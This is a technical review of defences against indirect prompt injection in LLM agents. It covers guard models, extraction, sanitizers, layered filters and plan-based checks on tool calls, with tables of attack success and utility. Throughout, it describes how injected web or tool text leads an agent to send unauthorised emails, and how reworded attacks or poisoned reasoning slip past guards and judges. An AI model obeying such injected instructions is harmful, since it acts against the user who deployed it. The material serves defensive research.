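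If p is the share of passages that are malicious, d the share of those that the filter catches and f its false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When p is very small, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false positive rate, f. Catching every attack would raise that share only from one in 527 to one in 501, but lowering f to 0.1% would raise it to about one in 12. At the rates on Meta's model card (97.5% detection and 1% false positives), about one alarm in 104 would be real.

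A false positive rate of 5% is realistic, even for a much larger model. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) asked general-purpose models to detect injections in web pages. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false positive rate of the frontier models, at 3.8–4.8% depending on how the page was presented. Published tests can hide the problem because they often contain about as many attacks as harmless items. If half the items in a test set were attacks, 95% of the example filter's alarms would be real.

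If the assistant blocks every flagged passage, it loses 526 harmless ones for each attack it stops, and five in every hundred attacks still get through. Asking the employee to review each alarm isn't much better, because someone who has dismissed several hundred false alarms in a row will probably dismiss the real one too. Sending flagged passages to a slower, more accurate model is more practical, since that model would have to read only about 5% of all passages.

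Cleaning can make false alarms less harmful, though not rarer. If the program removes one sentence from a harmless page, the quote usually remains. This works only if the cleaning is precise, and a sentence removed from the middle of a manual may be the one the user needed.

Whether to block or clean flagged text also depends on its source. If one passage in 100 from a source is malicious, about one in six of the same filter's alarms is correct, which makes blocking much easier to justify. A developer could therefore block flagged text from anonymous user reviews but clean flagged text from the company's own files.

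### Deleting the suspected passage

PromptArmor screens tool results with a general-purpose language model that has no special training. This guard model can also use the user's task to look for instructions that don't fit the request. It returns a verdict and, if it finds an injection, a copy of the offending passage. Ordinary code then searches the tool result for the copied words and deletes the match, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation because models don't always copy exactly. The agent receives everything else unchanged.

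One language model can guard another that has the same weakness, evidently because looking for an injection is a different task from doing the user's work without obeying one. Without a defence, attacks on Shi and colleagues' GPT-4.1 agent succeeded 54.5% of the time. When they used GPT-4.1 as the guard, no attack succeeded, and the guard missed only 0.13% of contaminated tool results and wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean ones. *BrowseSafe++* found the same gap between detecting injections and resisting them across fifteen models. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, it had flagged that injection in a separate detection test. In the other 26% it had not, which is a reason not to rely on this check alone.

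The quality of the guard model matters a great deal.

| Guard | False positive rate | Share of injections missed | Attack success | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 28.4% | 22.0% | 18.9% | 29.7% |
| PromptArmor, GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| PromptArmor, GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 72.0% |
| PromptArmor, o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 76.4% |

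GPT-3.5 missed 60% of injections until Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions, after which it performed well. The smallest model they tried, Qwen3-0.6B, wrongly flagged 63% of clean results. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, it missed 76% of injections instead. The 32-billion-parameter model in the same family made almost no errors with or without reasoning.

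Utility under attack is higher with the good guards than with no defence, because deleting the injected text removes a distraction and keeps the data the agent needs. Shi and colleagues did not report benign utility. The low false positive rates suggest that PromptArmor would reduce utility only slightly when there is no attack, but they were measured on AgentDojo's tool results, and the guard could still wrongly flag text in manuals or security reports.

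### Extracting only what the task needs

A guard that deletes malicious text passes on everything that it doesn't recognise as malicious, whereas extraction gives the agent only what it has asked for. Extraction resembles the cards in Cordon-MAS, but here the output goes to an agent that calls tools. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) splits extraction into two modules.

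The first, ParseData, begins before the tool runs. When the agent decides to call a tool, a language model must state what data it expects back, in what format and within what limits. For the supplier's page, it might expect a name, a price in pounds and a future delivery date. After the tool returns its result, the model extracts only the values that fit these specifications. An instruction to email a stranger is not a price or a date, so the model should leave it out even if the attack is new. However, a language model applies the specifications instead of ordinary code, so the protection still relies on a model that reads the attacker's text.

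Formats don't help when the task needs a long piece of prose, such as an email to summarise. The second module, CheckTool, gives such text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool in response. If it doesn't, the text goes through; otherwise, the program can reject the text or have the model remove the parts that prompted the call.

Yu, Cheng and Liu tested the two modules together on AgentDojo with three open-weight models, using the attack that had worked best against undefended agents.

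| Agent model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, both modules | Benign utility, no defence | Benign utility, both modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 0.5% | 61.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 45.4% |

With both modules, almost no attacks got through, but the best of the three models lost nearly half of its benign utility. Much of that loss came from CheckTool. With ParseData alone, Qwen3-32B completed 63.9% of tasks, and its average attack success rate over several kinds of attack was 0.8%. Adding CheckTool reduced that rate to 0.1% but lowered utility by more than 18 points. Yu, Cheng and Liu found that in CheckTool, models with stronger reasoning more often mistook ordinary data for a trigger and removed it. ParseData showed the opposite tendency. When ParseData also received the full conversation,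 Qwen3-32B's benign utility rose to 72.2%, but Llama 3.1 70B did worse.

Extraction can't filter out a false value that has the right format. If the agent looks up a doctor's email address in order to send a payment, and an attacker has supplied a different address, ParseData will pass it on. CheckTool won't catch this either, because no unexpected tool call follows. Yu, Cheng and Liu left this problem open, and said that AgentDojo mainly tests for unauthorised tool calls, not altered arguments.

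### Rewriting the whole result

The Sanitizer of Bhagwatkar and colleagues makes the largest change. A language model receives the user's request, the arguments of the tool call and the full tool result. It rewrites the result without the suspected instructions, adds an explanation of what it removed, and passes this version to the agent. It processes every result this way, without a separate detector to decide which ones need cleaning. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested a companion model, the Minimizer, which trims private data from outgoing tool calls.

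With GPT-4o as the agent, the Sanitizer had the best combination of security and utility among the defences they ran themselves.

| Defence | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: benign utility | AgentDojo: utility under attack | τ-bench: attack success | τ-bench: benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 56.1% | 51.7% |
| Spotlighting | 41.7% | 71.7% | 55.6% | 52.6% | 51.7% |
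| Detector | 8.0% | 41.5% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% | 59.1% |

On AgentDojo, Spotlighting stopped far fewer attacks than the Sanitizer and lowered benign utility more. The detector stopped most attacks but lowered benign utility more than four times as much as the Sanitizer did. These attacks were static, and the Sanitizer did worse when Bhagwatkar and colleagues used adaptive ones. They also argue that the test sets have flaws, which probably helped produce the zeros.

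The nine-point fall in benign utility on AgentDojo, from 83.0 ± 5.3 to 74.1 ± 5.8, is uncertain because the reported ranges overlap. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found nine tasks that went wrong in at least two of three runs with the Sanitizer, about 9% of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. In seven of them, they concluded, the Sanitizer had kept the necessary information and the agent had made a mistake. In the other two, the Sanitizer had removed something the task required.

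They take this to mean that most of the loss comes from variation in the agent's behaviour. That may be too generous to the Sanitizer, because performance on these tasks had dropped when they added it, and a rewritten result can mislead an agent by changing the layout or emphasis even if it keeps every fact. Running the seven tasks many more times with and without the Sanitizer would help to settle this.

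The two removals are also hard to reconcile with another of their findings, that the Sanitizer had no false positives and missed 0.47% of attacks. A count of results wrongly classified as attacks may miss useful details lost in rewriting. The office assistant could have this problem if the third supplier's page said to quote a reference number when ordering. A cautious rewrite might drop that line because it is an instruction in untrusted text, but the manager would need the number to get the quoted price.

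Rewriting every result also takes more computation than labelling it. The agent with the Sanitizer produced 2.67 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. This was about the same as with CaMeL, a more elaborate defence that restricts what the agent's code can do. But the agent with the Sanitizer finished one set of banking and chat tasks under attack in about 56 minutes, compared with 140 with CaMeL.

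## Combining filters and guard agents in stages

Most methods for screening and cleaning text let some attacks through, so developers often run several in a row. The office assistant could use a filter on the third supplier's page, a prompt that marks the page as untrusted, and a guard agent that checks the finished summary. Whether a later stage is worth adding depends on how many attacks it stops that the earlier stages missed. If it misses the same attacks, it adds delay and false alarms but hardly any protection.

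### What a second stage adds

If the first stage misses a share m of attacks, and the second misses a share c of the attacks that passed the first, the two together miss m × c. Developers often know only the second stage's miss rate when it is tested alone on all attacks. That rate equals c only if the two stages' errors are independent. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks.

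*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap on 560 agent actions that a check should block. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for patterns. The others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
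| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Of the 59 actions that one judge missed, the rules missed only seven, but another judge missed 29 of them. Choosing judges from different companies did not remove the overlap. Some dangerous actions are hard for any judge to recognise, and Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the excess overlap to this, depending on how the analysis measures difficulty. Yang reports that *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found correlated failures in all fifteen pairs of defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training.

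Improving one stage may not improve the combination. An extension for cloud services lowered the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses, but it caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had let through. Even a stage with independent errors has to work well on its own. The original rules missed 53% of a set of cloud and infrastructure actions that they did not target. Yang tested ready-made actions and no attacker adapted to the checks, so these results show how errors can overlap, not how well the checks stop injections.

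*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against attacks that try to extract secrets. Combining defences that all relied on the model still let some secrets leak, although the worst leak was much less severe than with any of them alone. A separate output filter, used alone, prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks.

A developer also has to decide what happens when two stages disagree. Suppose their errors are independent, and each stage misses 10% of attacks and flags 5% of clean pages. If the program blocks every page that either stage flags, it misses 1% of attacks but blocks 9.75% of clean pages. If it blocks a page only when both stages flag it, it blocks 0.25% of clean pages but misses 19% of attacks.

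### A filter, a structured prompt and a check on the response

*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, by Ramakrishnan and Balaji, describes a defence for RAG systems with three stages. It starts with a similarity filter, which converts each retrieved passage p into an embedding eₚ and compares this with stored embeddings of clean passages (R) and known attacks (A):

score(p) = α × d(eₚ, R) − β × d(eₚ, A)

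Here d is the cosine distance to the nearest member of the set, and α and β are weights. A passage scores high if it is unlike every clean example and close to a known attack. If both weights were 1, a passage at a distance of 0.6 from the nearest clean example and 0.2 from the nearest attack would score 0.4. An ordinary supplier's quote, at distances of 0.1 and 0.7, would score −0.6. The filter sends passages that score above a threshold for further checking, and it also searches for suspicious keywords. Ramakrishnan and Balaji give no values for the weights or the threshold.

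Unlike a trained classifier, a similarity filter can cover a new attack as soon as the developer adds an example to the list. However, it recognises only text that resembles the examples. Here, one embedding also represents a whole passage, so a single malicious sentence in a long quote may barely change the embedding.

The structured prompt begins with fixed system instructions and a warning about injected text. The documents follow, each between start and end markers, and the user's question comes last. This is close to delimiting, the form of spotlighting that Hines and colleagues advised against.

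The last stage checks the model's response. It compares the answer's length, tone and content with what the question would normally produce, and uses a small classifier to look for signs that the model has followed an injected instruction or disclosed information. If either check flags a problem, the system removes the offending part or, in severe cases, rejects the whole answer.

Ramakrishnan and Balaji tested the stages on seven models with 500 clean contexts and 847 attack cases built from 200 templates. The third column below is calculated from their attack success rates.

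| Defence | Attack success | Share of remaining attacks that pass the added stage | False positive rate | Performance kept on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | none | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Similarity filter | 41.0% | 56% | 8.2% | 97.1% |
| Filter and structured prompt | 23.4% | 57% | 6.4% | 95.8% |
| All three stages | 8.7% | 37% | 5.7% | 94.3% |

Multiplying the three shares gives about 12%, and 12% of the original 73.2% is roughly the final 8.7%. The response check has the best share, but this doesn't show that it would work best alone, because it was tested only on attacks that got past the other two stages. Those attacks were also harder than average, since the filter cut the success of the simplest attacks by 78% but that of the most sophisticated by only 42%.

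The filter and the prompt seem to overlap. Ramakrishnan and Balaji report that the structured prompt reduces the success of two kinds of attack by 62–67%: those that redefine the model's task and those that subtly change how it understands its role. When they added the prompt after the filter, success fell by only 43% for the first kind and 50% for the second. If the higher figures describe the prompt by itself, the filter had already stopped some of the attacks that the prompt would have stopped.

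Adding stages that can each block a page normally raises the false positive rate, but here the rate fell. Ramakrishnan and Balaji explain that the response check examines what the model did, so it can clear a harmless passage that the filter flagged for its wording. This would account for the drop from 32 false alarms to about 28 in the 500 clean contexts. It can't account for the earlier drop from 41 to 32, which came with the structured prompt, and they give no reason for it. The response check can also wrongly clear an attack that the filter flagged, although it clearly stopped more attacks than it released.

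It is doubtful how much of this would carry over to the office assistant. The models date from 2023 and include GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2. With a newer model, the stages may have far fewer attacks left to stop. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DefenseComposer* that attacks on an undefended agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded only 0.8% of the time, though they used different attacks. Ramakrishnan and Balaji also used static attacks, and they acknowledge that an attacker could design new ones to pass the response check.

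The 94.3% performance figure comes largely from MMLU and HellaSwag, multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and common-sense reasoning. An agent could do well on both and still fail to compare three quotes because the filter had blocked one of them.

More importantly, none of the cases they describe involves a real tool call. Each consists of a question, a retrieved text containing an attack, and the behaviour expected of the model. The response check runs just before the user receives the answer, which may be too late for an agent. If the third supplier's page makes the assistant email a stranger, the email is sent before the assistant writes its closing message, which may look normal.

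### Guard agents before and after the model

*A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with language model guards before and after the working model. A coordinator agent first classifies the user's message. If it judges the message to be an attack, it returns a fixed refusal instead of passing the message to the working model. A guard agent checks the working model's answer, enforces format rules, and can remove sensitive strings.

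The researchers tested the coordinator set-up, a chain in which the guard checks every answer, and a simple rule filter. They repeated 55 distinct attacks to make 400 runs on two older models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B. Half of the runs had no defence. In those, attacks succeeded in 30 of the 100 baseline runs for the rule filter, 10 of 50 for the coordinator and 15 of 50 for the chain. No attack succeeded in the 200 runs with defences on.

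This shows that the guards can recognise these particular attacks. It doesn't show that they are better than rules, because the rule filter also reached zero, as expected given that its patterns were taken from the same set of attacks. Since every set-up reached zero, the test can't rank the defences or show whether a coordinator and a guard work better together. Zero successes in 50 runs is also compatible with a true attack success rate of several per cent.

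Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues say their defences preserved normal use, but report no results on harmless requests. A coordinator that refused every message would have had the same attack success rate.

The attacks also came through the user's message, where the coordinator looks for them. The employee's request to compare three quotes is harmless, so the coordinator would pass it on. The assistant would then open the third supplier's page, which the coordinator never checks. The guard would see only the final answer. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues say that indirect injection needs further study.

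### The same similarity check at six points

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *ChannelGuard*, put checks inside the system, where text passes from one part to another. Their test system is a team of agents. A planner divides a question into subtasks, three workers answer them using a tool and a shared memory, and a synthesizer combines the answers. The same similarity check runs at six points:

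- on the user's request, before the planner reads it
- on each subtask, before a worker reads it
- on the tool's result, before a worker reads it
- on stored memory, when a worker retrieves it
- on each worker's answer, before it goes to memory or to a verifier
- on the combined answers, before the synthesizer reads them

Each check compares every sentence s of the text t with every phrase b on a list of 20 attack phrases:

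risk(t) = max cos(e(s), e(b))

The function e converts a sentence into an embedding, and cos is the similarity between two embeddings. Because the risk is the maximum similarity, one suspicious sentence is enough to make it high. If the closest matches for three sentences were 0.15, 0.20 and 0.71, the risk would be 0.71. This avoids the problem of using a single embedding for a whole passage.

The check blocks text with a risk of 0.60 or more. It keeps only the first two sentences of text with a risk between 0.42 and 0.60, and passes text below 0.42 unchanged. Each check takes about 5 milliseconds and does not call a language model.

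A verifier, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then rates the safety of each worker's answer from 0 to 1. It does this five times because ratings can vary between attempts. It rates finished text, not tool calls.

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues ran each attack on 30 questions. In the direct attacks, the user's message contained a plainly worded injection. The reworded attacks kept the same goal but avoided the wording on the list.

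| Agent model | Direct attack, no ChannelGuard | Direct attack, ChannelGuard | Reworded attack, no ChannelGuard | Reworded attack, ChannelGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33% | 17% | 67% | 67% |
| Qwen3-4B | 80% | 3% | 63% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 10% | 57% | 57% |

ChannelGuard's improvements on Qwen and Llama against direct attacks are far too large to be chance, but its improvement on GPT-5 could be. It made almost no difference against reworded attacks. Checking at six points doesn't help catch them, because all six checks use the same list, so text that passes one will pass the next unless an agent has changed it in between.

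Removing checks one at a time confirmed that checks on the same route add little to each other. Without the check on the user's request, direct attacks succeeded 73% of the time on Qwen and 77% on Llama. Removing any other single check did not change either model's attack success rate.

The other checks cover text that enters by another route. The check on tool results blocked all 30 attacks hidden in those results on each of five models, but only two of these 150 attacks had succeeded without ChannelGuard, both on Qwen. The tool was a mock-up, and an attack counted as successful if a harmless marker appeared in the final answer, so the tests don't show whether the checks would prevent a harmful tool call.

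The phrase list also partly matched the test. Six of its 20 phrases accounted for all the blocks on Qwen and Llama, and the phrase that matched most often contained the test's success marker. The matches did not depend on the marker alone, because when the experimenters replaced it in the attacks with random text, the check on tool results still blocked 30 of 30 attacks on Qwen and 28 of 30 on Llama.

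Two other filters did much better on the reworded attacks. A language model used as a classifier stopped all of them on Qwen and Llama, though 43% still succeeded on GPT-5. SmoothLLM, which makes several altered copies of the input and takes a vote, reduced the success rate to between 13% and 20%. Both filters screened only the user's request. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues suggest using such defences for user requests and keeping the similarity checks for tools and memory, but they did not test the combination.

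The repeated ratings were less useful than they could have been, because the verifier accepted answers on which its ratings disagreed. An answer rated 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 passes because its average of 0.6 is above the cutoff of 0.5, even though two of the ratings are the lowest possible. In the GPT-5 runs, 354 answers passed despite widely varying ratings, and 69 of them came from runs in which the attack succeeded. Rejecting all such answers would have caught those 69 but also discarded 285 others, most of them safe. With five ratings per answer, the verifier also used more than 60% of all tokens in the Qwen and Llama runs.

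### Working out which stage stopped an attack

Two systems can have the same attack success rate for different reasons. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues recorded what stopped each attack: one of ChannelGuard's checks, a filter run by the company hosting the model, or neither. They pooled 90 runs per model, covering one kind of attack on tool results and two on memory.

| Agent model | No ChannelGuard: provider's filter | No ChannelGuard: neither | No ChannelGuard: attack succeeded | ChannelGuard: its own checks | ChannelGuard: provider's filter | ChannelGuard: neither |
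|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on Azure | 54 | 36 | 0 | 32 | 22 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 84 | 6 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Without ChannelGuard, GPT-5 had an attack success rate of zero, but Azure's filter accounted for 54 of its 90 safe outcomes. A developer who saw only the success rate might credit GPT-5 with all 90 and move the system to a host without that filter. The count doesn't show how many attacks would succeed there, because GPT-5 might have resisted some of the 54 by itself. No attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet or Haiku, which had no provider's filter in these tests.

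Hossain, Nipu and colleagues attribute the outcomes in the "neither" columns to the agent's model, but these outcomes include runs in which the separate Claude verifier flagged an answer and the system refused to reply. This happened in 59 of Qwen's 84 cases, in a set-up the researchers call undefended. Much less of the result is therefore due to Qwen itself than the table suggests.

The first stage to stop an attack may also be stopping one that would have failed anyway. ChannelGuard's checks stopped all 90 attacks on Llama, but none of those attacks had succeeded without the checks. They also stopped all 90 on Qwen, where six had succeeded without them. The count of 90 therefore greatly overstates the checks' immediate effect, though they could still be valuable on Llama if the model is later changed.

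The usual way to check whether a stage is necessary is to switch it off and repeat the test. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) found this method used for 16 of 19 layered defences, but shows that the result can depend on how the stage is switched off. In a gateway that checks tool calls, switching off one stage changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on how it was done. The gateway blocks anything that its stages leave unresolved. In such a design, removing the stage that settles borderline cases could leave many of them blocked, so the stage would seem to contribute little. Replacing it with one that approves everything would let those cases through and make its contribution look much larger.

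### Stages that help and stages that interfere

The tests by Chen and colleagues are more relevant to the office assistant because they used agents that call simulated tools in AgentDojo. The researchers compared 65 configurations of 13 defences, including each defence alone, with an undefended agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, static attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time and benign utility was 80%.

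Cleaning tool results in two stages worked no better than cleaning them in one. Attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time with only PromptArmor, 8.8% with only CommandSans, which removes text that resembles a command, and 9.6% with both. The differences amount to one or two runs in 240, so the second cleaner probably had no effect.

Pairs of defences that only changed or filtered text had an average attack success rate of 7.1%, compared with 1.7% for pairs that combined a text defence with a limit or check on tool calls. In the two groups, combining defences lowered the rate by only 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points compared with using the better defence in each pair alone, so most of the difference between the groups came from the limits and checks on tool calls, which were more effective by themselves.

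Stages can add more protection when they cover different attack routes. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested four defences in a team of six agents: signatures on messages between agents, sanitizers on everything that enters or leaves an agent, limits on each agent's tools, and a monitor for unusual message patterns. Signatures cut the success rate of attacks sent between agents from 31% to 2.8%, and sanitizers cut the rate for attacks in tool results from 43% to 9.5%, but neither worked against the other kind of attack. With all four defences, the rates fell to 1.2% for attacks between agents and 4.6% for attacks in tool results.

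The same tests suggest that the defences overlap somewhat against attacks that manipulate the agent coordinating the others. Each of the four defences made these attacks less successful on its own. If their effects had been independent, about 1.3% of the attacks would have succeeded against all four. The measured rate was 3.4%, a difference of only about three attacks in 150. Paul and Nandy give an overall rate of 4.2% with all the defences, but their figures for the separate kinds of attack average 3.2%.

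A stage can also damage the text that the next one needs. Chen and colleagues combined spotlighting, PromptArmor, a check on tool calls and CommandSans. No static attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks (5%), compared with at least 57.5% when it used any one of the four defences alone. The researchers traced 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between the defences, and only six to a fault that one defence also showed when used alone.

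In one task, spotlighting added marker characters to a file's number, and the tool then reported that no such file existed. In another, spotlighting lengthened a short title enough for CommandSans to inspect it, and CommandSans deleted a word that the user wanted to copy. Running CommandSans first fixed the second problem, because it ignores very short text. The office assistant could lose a supplier's reference number in the same way.

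How badly the stages interfere with each other depends on the agent's model. With the same four defences, the agent completed 47.5% of harmless tasks using Qwen-Max, 50% using DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 5% using Gemini. Chen and colleagues raised the Gemini figure to 35% by preserving the record of where each cleaned piece of text came from. Attack success stayed at zero, but the Gemini agent still completed less than half as many tasks as it did without any defence.

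## Checking tool calls against the user's request alone

Test results from Chen and colleagues supported checking tool calls over cleaning text further. But a verifier agent is also a language model, so an attacker may be able to mislead it. If the verifier reads the third supplier's page to decide whether an email is appropriate, the page can contain instructions for the verifier as well as for the assistant.

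One remedy is to isolate the verifier from untrusted text. It receives the employee's request and the proposed tool call, but not the page, so injected instructions can't reach it directly. They can still reach it indirectly, because the assistant has read the page and writes the arguments that the verifier checks. Isolation also leaves the verifier with less context. It can confirm that the employee wanted an email sent to the manager, but it can't check the third supplier's price without the page.

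Published designs differ in which component they isolate from untrusted text. Chrome isolates the model that approves each action, while PlanGuard, SIEVE and IPIGuard isolate a planner that sets out the expected tool calls before the agent reads anything. These three designs leave the rest of the work to models more exposed to untrusted text.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

In Chrome, a planning model reads web pages and proposes actions. The User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini, checks each proposed action before it reaches the browser. According to Parker, the Critic decides whether the action serves the user's stated goal, and it receives metadata about the action but no "unfiltered untrustworthy web content". If it vetoes the action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which can try something else. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control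 to the user.

Parker acknowledges that the Critic has less context than the planning model, but says its job is also simpler because it only approves or rejects. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, recommend the same approach for any model that makes security decisions. The model would read a short structured record, such as a proposed change to a plan, and answer one narrow question about that record. This gives an attacker less influence over what the model reads.

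How well the Critic's isolation works depends on what counts as metadata, which Google has not specified. Without button labels and message text, the Critic would have little information about what an action does. But an attacker may have influenced both, because the labels come from the page and the messages come from a model that has read the page. A veto also leaves the injected text in the planning model's input, so the Critic may have to catch several bad proposals in a row.

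Chrome has other protections in case the Critic fails. Before making a purchase or sending a message, the agent tries to get the user's permission or asks the user to complete the step. Ordinary code also limits the web addresses the model composes to known, public ones, because an address can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

Google's posts don't report the Critic's success rate or how often it rejects an action the user wanted. In August 2026, Berschadski wrote that the Critic "vetoes the action instantly" when an injection tries to hijack the agent, but gave no figures.

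### PlanGuard's planner and judge

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, give an isolated planner only the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. The planner lists the tool calls that the task should need, with their arguments. The agent then works as usual, and PlanGuard compares each call it proposes with the list:

1. If the tool and arguments exactly match an entry, the call runs.
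2. If the tool is not on the list, PlanGuard blocks the call.
3. If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the difference is harmless.

The judge is necessary because two models may write the same argument differently. For example, the planner might write "last_week" and the agent "lastweek".

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 attack cases, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, the planner and the judge. To stop the model's safety training from masking the effect of the defence, they told the agent to obey any commands it found in tool results.

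| Set-up | Direct harm: attack success | Data theft: attack success | Direct harm: false positives | Data theft: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.9% | 88.7% | none | none |
| Exact matching only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.0% | 38.0% |
| Exact matching and judge | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 3.3% |

Exact matching alone stopped every attack, so the judge's measured benefit was fewer false alarms. The test gives little evidence of whether the judge can recognise a malicious argument in a tool call. InjecAgent has 17 user tools and 62 attacker tools, so most of the injected calls probably used a tool that was not on the list and never reached the judge. Gong and Deng do not report how many injected calls reached it.

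The judge receives the user's request, the list, the proposed call and the reasoning the agent wrote before making it. The reasoning can explain a harmless difference, but it also gives untrusted content a way to influence the judge. An agent misled by a page may write that the altered call is what the user wanted. Gong and Deng make the same criticism of defences that ask an agent to analyse its own intent, since a compromised model's reasoning is likely to be compromised too, but they do not apply it to their own judge.

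Gong and Deng consider an attack on the judge through the arguments of a call, but think it would be difficult in practice. The attacker would have to make the agent copy a complex instruction into one argument, and a field for a date or an amount would usually reject the extra text. This protection is weaker for the body of an email, which can hold any text, and it doesn't cover the agent's reasoning. They did not test an adaptive attack or a judge that never sees the reasoning.

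PlanGuard needs extra model calls for the planner and the judge. Gong and Deng call this a necessary trade-off but don't measure the added time or tokens. They also give no figures for benign utility, so it is unclear how many tasks the agent would finish.

### When SIEVE calls a model

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SIEVE*, use ordinary code for the calls it can settle and a language model for the others. Before the agent starts, a model turns the user's request and the tool descriptions into an "intent graph". Each node is an expected tool call, and the links between nodes show the order. The graph also states where each argument should come from:

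- a fixed value in the user's request, such as the manager's address
- a named field in an earlier tool's output, such as the price in a database record
- an earlier tool's output as a whole, if the planner can't tell where in it the value will be

SIEVE runs a proposed call without further review if the call matches exactly one expected call whose turn has come, and if every argument specified in the graph equals the value that the code looks up. It sends every other call to a model, the adjudicator. Some of these calls conflict with the graph because they use an unexpected tool or the wrong value. Code can't check others, for example because the value is somewhere in a page of prose. Unlike PlanGuard, SIEVE does not automatically block a tool the planner didn't expect.

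The adjudicator rates how necessary the call is for the user's task. SIEVE combines this rating with three others that don't require another model call to the adjudicator:

score = 0.7N + 0.1M + 0.1P + 0.1(1 − R)

Here N is the adjudicator's rating, M is the similarity between the user's request and the agent's reason for the call, P is the reliability of the source and R is the risk of the tool. SIEVE approves a call that scores at least 0.8, blocks one that scores 0.5 or less, and asks the user about anything in between. Sending an email has a risk of 0.5. If N were 0.9, M 0.8 and P 0.5, the call would score 0.81 and SIEVE would approve it. If N were only 0.6, the call would score 0.60 and SIEVE would ask the user.

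The model that draws the graph is isolated from untrusted text, but the adjudicator is exposed to it because it reads earlier tool results along with the request and the proposed call. The adjudicator is instructed to treat these results as a source of facts and not as authorisation for new actions, but it may not follow that rule. Access to the results also lets it compare a figure in an email with the document the figure came from.

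Liang and colleagues tested SIEVE on AgentDojo and on AgentLure, whose tasks require the agent to work out what to do from what it reads.

| Test and agent model | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: SIEVE | Benign utility: no defence | Benign utility: SIEVE | Utility under attack: no defence | Utility under attack: SIEVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLure, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.1% | 5.9% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 47.5% | 43.8% |
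| AgentLure, Kimi K2.6 | 21.6% | 4.7% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 34.1% | 39.4% |
| AgentLure, GPT-5.4 mini | 22.5% | 2.5% | 90.0% | 85.0% | 31.9% | 20.6% |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 0.3% | 89.7% | 87.6% | 81.7% | 86.4% |

SIEVE lowered benign utility by at most five points in any of these tests, but utility under attack fell by 11 points with GPT-5.4 mini. A simulator that knew only the original request answered SIEVE's questions to the user.

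On harmless AgentLure tasks with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the agent and the defence together used about 17,800 tokens per task, including 4,800 for the defence. SIEVE called the adjudicator about twice per task. A version that sent every monitored call to the adjudicator used 3.6 calls and 20,200 tokens per task, and completed the same share of tasks. Liang and colleagues made this comparison only on harmless tasks, so it does not show whether reviewing every call would have stopped more attacks.

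### IPIGuard's graph of tool dependencies

*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the agent follow a plan instead of comparing its calls with one afterwards. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, a model draws a graph of the tool calls the task requires. A link from one call to another means the second needs the result of the first. For the supplier comparison, the graph would contain calls to read the two files and the web page, followed by a call to send one email. The model would fill in the manager's address if it was available and mark the body of the email as unknown.

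The agent then makes the calls in order and fills in the unknown arguments from earlier results. It can't add a payment or a second email, whatever the page contains. An and colleagues relax this rule for read-only tools, so the agent can, for example, open a document linked from a message.

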